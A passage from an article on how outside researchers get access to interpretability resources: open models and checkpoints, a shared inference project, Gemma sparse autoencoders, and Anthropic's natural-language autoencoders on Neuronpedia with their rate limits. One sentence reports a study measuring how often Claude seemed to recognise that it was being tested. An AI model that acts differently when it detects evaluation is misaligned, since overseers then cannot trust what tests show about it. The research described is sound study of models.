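Wiblin notes in his summary of Nanda's views that interpretability research takes fewer resources to start than most machine learning research. The Clock and Pizza networks had one layer, and a student could train them on modest hardware. It is harder to test whether a finding holds for large models.

Open models solve part of this problem. Gurnee and Tegmark mapped cities and dates in Llama-2, and Michaud tested his theory of scaling on Pythia. In his interview, Michaud singled out EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, for also releasing checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. He used them to build a website that shows how a model learns to predict particular tokens, which he could not have done with only the finished model.

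The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing project that Bau leads at Northeastern, runs large open models on its own machines so that researchers elsewhere can read and change their activations. This helps groups that can't afford the hardware, but it doesn't give anyone access to the internals of Claude or Gemini.

Companies have released expensive tools as well. Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage, and about as much computing as went into GPT-3, to train its SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. No university group of Tegmark's size could have done that. Engels and Kantamneni used these SAEs for a probing study, which Google DeepMind later cited when it gave SAEs a lower priority.

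Kantamneni's later work is also available to outsiders. Anthropic released code for training NLAs, along with trained NLAs for two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone can try them on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. Researchers can also automate experiments through the site, with up to 120 requests an hour and 16 tokens per request, or 1,920 tokens an hour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response when they measured how often Claude seemed to recognise a test, so an outsider could examine a little under 40 responses an hour in the same way. This is enough for a student project, and people who need more can ask for a higher limit.

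The website's developers also invite outsiders to design better tests of NLAs, which sometimes produce false explanations. University researchers could do this well because it takes patience and scepticism more than computing power, and because they have less reason than Anthropic's employees to want the method to succeed.

But the released tools don't let outsiders check most of what the companies report about their own models. Anthropic's researchers could explain Claude's unexpected answers in Russian because they were able to search its training data. A student using the same tool on an open model can learn the method, but couldn't have searched Claude's training data.
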